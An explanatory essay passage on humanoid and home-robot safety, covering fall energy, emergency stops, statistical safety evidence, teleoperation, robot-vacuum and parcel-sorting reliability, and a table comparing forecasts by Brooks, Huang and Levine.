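People who have stood safely next to a small humanoid may underestimate the danger of a large one. Doubling every dimension of a robot multiplies its mass by eight, so a leg moving at the same speed has eight times the energy. The larger robot also has twice as far to fall, so toppling over releases 16 times as much energy. In January 2026 Brooks noted that many companies were introducing lighter humanoids. These are safer, but they can't carry much or support an elderly person who needs help to stand.

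Current safety rules don't fit walking robots well. Industrial and warehouse robots must have a red emergency button that cuts the power to the motors. Cutting the power to a robot balancing on two legs can make it fall on the person who pressed the button. Brooks's company Rethink Robotics had a similar problem with its two-armed factory robots, whose arms could have dropped on someone when the power was cut. The company designed a circuit that turned the unpowered motors into brakes. Brooks thinks a comparable solution may be possible for walking robots but still has to be invented.

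A reader who appeared to speak for Agility Robotics, which makes the humanoid Digit, replied to Brooks's September essay, saying that work was under way to extend industrial safety standards to humanoids. Until then, companies can keep the robots behind barriers, as they do with ordinary industrial arms. The reader conservatively estimated that a robot could safely leave its enclosure in an industrial setting within two years, or by around autumn 2027. Brooks, who once stood too close to a Digit when it fell, doubted that estimate. Barriers solve the safety problem in a warehouse, but they aren't practical in a family's home.

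A robot that doesn't walk can also be dangerous. An arm fixed to a kitchen counter can spill boiling oil or leave the gas on, and its developer can't let it learn to avoid fires by trial and error. A model's common sense may prevent many such accidents, but the developer still has to show that it prevents enough of them. Suppose families would accept one serious injury a year for every 10,000 robots. By the rule of three, the developer would need 30,000 robot-years without an injury to show that it had met this standard. That would take 30 years with 1,000 robots, or less than four months with 100,000. The developer, like Waymo, would therefore have to start selling before it had statistical proof of safety.

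Caring for elderly people combines most of these difficulties, because the robot has to touch someone fragile, judge forces well and never drop the person. In mid-2026 Brooks wrote that nobody had reliably demonstrated a robot that could do even one elder-care task, such as helping a person out of bed.

### Robot forecasts in late 2026

Most of the recent forecasts about robots haven't reached their dates. The table includes two of Brooks's "no earlier than" forecasts from 2018.

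| Forecaster and date | Predicted event | Due | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brooks, 2018 | Laboratory demonstration of a robot that carries a package from a van into a house | No earlier than 2025 | None by mid-2026 |
| Brooks, 2018 | Laboratory demonstration of a robot that can get around almost any US home | No earlier than 2026 | None by mid-2026 |
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia, March 2025 | Humanoids overcome their remaining limits | In "a few years", and under five | Open |
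| Levine, September 2025 | A robot does a job competently for people who want it done | 2026 or 2027 | Open |
| Levine, September 2025 | A robot runs a home by itself | 2030 | Open |
| Brooks, September 2025 | First profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity | After September 2035 | Open |
| Head of a humanoid company, by January 2026 | Humanoids in 10% of US households | 2030 | Open |

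Scientific American contrasts Huang's forecast with Brooks's to show how widely people in the field disagree. The Robot Report counts Huang and Elon Musk among the technology leaders who think humanoids will be able to perform surgery, replace factory workers or act as butlers within a few years. Musk has said that Optimus, Tesla's humanoid, could bring in $30 trillion in revenue.

Levine's "one or two" years was closer to a hope than a forecast. He told Patel that it was hard to say, and that anything under ten years was realistic. His definition is easy to meet, since robot vacuum cleaners have been doing a job people want done for more than twenty years. His estimate is informative only if it refers to robots that run general-purpose models. Physical Intelligence's box-assembling and coffee-making robots were still experiments in May 2026.

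The claim about 10% of households is much bolder. It would require about 13 million robots in the five years to the end of 2030, or 2.6 million a year. iRobot, which Brooks co-founded, has put 55 million cleaning robots in homes worldwide, an average of about 2.3 million a year since it launched the Roomba in 2002. A Roomba is far cheaper and simpler than a humanoid.

Sales figures alone can't show whether these forecasts were right, because a company can sell a home robot and have a person control it from another building. In January 2026 Brooks wrote that every humanoid company's plan for working in customers' homes involved teleoperation, and that the companies also used it in live demonstrations of manipulation. Such a robot may be useful, but if each one needs its own operator, the family is in effect hiring a cleaner who works remotely. A fair test would measure how many hours the robots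 work for paying customers and how much of that time a person is controlling them.

Investors have been more optimistic than some of the engineers. Investors valued Figure at $39 billion in a September 2025 funding round, according to Fortune (2025). Three months later, Agility's chief technology officer told the Wall Street Journal, in a remark Brooks quotes, that his company was still trying to work out how to make a humanoid that does useful work. Brooks has an interest too, because his company Robust.AI sells wheeled warehouse robots that compete with humanoids for the same customers and investors.

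### Vacuum cleaners and parcels

Robot vacuum cleaners are the best evidence that robots can be widely deployed when their mistakes do little harm. A vacuum that misses a patch of carpet can clean it the next day, and one that gets stuck under a sofa waits until someone pulls it out. It is too light and low to fall on anyone. Families bought robot vacuums without proof that they cleaned better than a person.

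But robot vacuums are poor evidence that robots will quickly progress from a narrow job to broader ones. More than two decades after the Roomba's launch, Brooks praises two newer home robots for finding their way around a house, yet neither can climb a step. Early vacuums didn't run models that could learn new skills from experience, so Levine could reasonably say they weren't a test of this part of his argument. Despite the Roomba's wide deployment, its maker, iRobot, was bankrupt by December 2025.

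Goldberg reports that Ambi's robots, which do paid work in warehouses, sorted over 100 million parcels in four years and collected 22 years of robot data. If the 22 years are operating time, each robot handled about 520 parcels an hour. He says the robots drop a parcel "a few times an hour" and people help when this happens. At three drops an hour, the robots would handle about 99.4% of parcels without dropping them.

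That is slightly more than two nines of reliability, while a car needs about seven. It is enough for a business because a worker can pick up a dropped parcel. Brooks, who is pessimistic about robot fingers, agrees that suction grippers have become much better at picking objects from jumbled piles, in laboratories and in real use.

### Which robot jobs resemble driving

Self-driving cars are a fair reference class for a robot job if the robot's rare failures can seriously hurt someone, even when its typical mistakes are harmless.

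| Job | Typical mistake | Worst likely mistake | Resembles driving? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting parcels behind a barrier | Dropped parcel | Damaged goods | No |
| Vacuuming floors | Missed patch | Damaged belongings | No |
| Folding laundry with a small fixed arm | Creased shirt | Pinched finger | Mostly not |
| Loading a dishwasher in a family kitchen | Broken plate | A child cut by a knife or broken glass | Partly |
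| Cooking | Burnt food | House fire | Yes |
| Carrying loads on two legs among people | Dropped load | Robot falls on someone | Yes |
| Lifting a frail person | Discomfort | Fatal fall | Yes |

Forecasts for sorting and vacuuming robots would have been far too pessimistic if they had been based on the history of self-driving cars. But even a harmless robot can arrive later than predicted for other reasons, such as a high price, slow speed or difficulty finding objects by touch.

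The car forecasts are most relevant to the lower rows. The median forecast took at least twice as long as predicted to come true, and the same delay would move Levine's five-year date for a robot that runs a home from 2030 to 2035 or later. Someone who expects general AI models to make robots much easier to build could reasonably use a smaller multiplier. But a robot that runs a home has to cook as well as fold the laundry, so Levine's forecast includes jobs that his argument about mistakes that do little harm doesn't cover. A robot that didn't cook could arrive years earlier.
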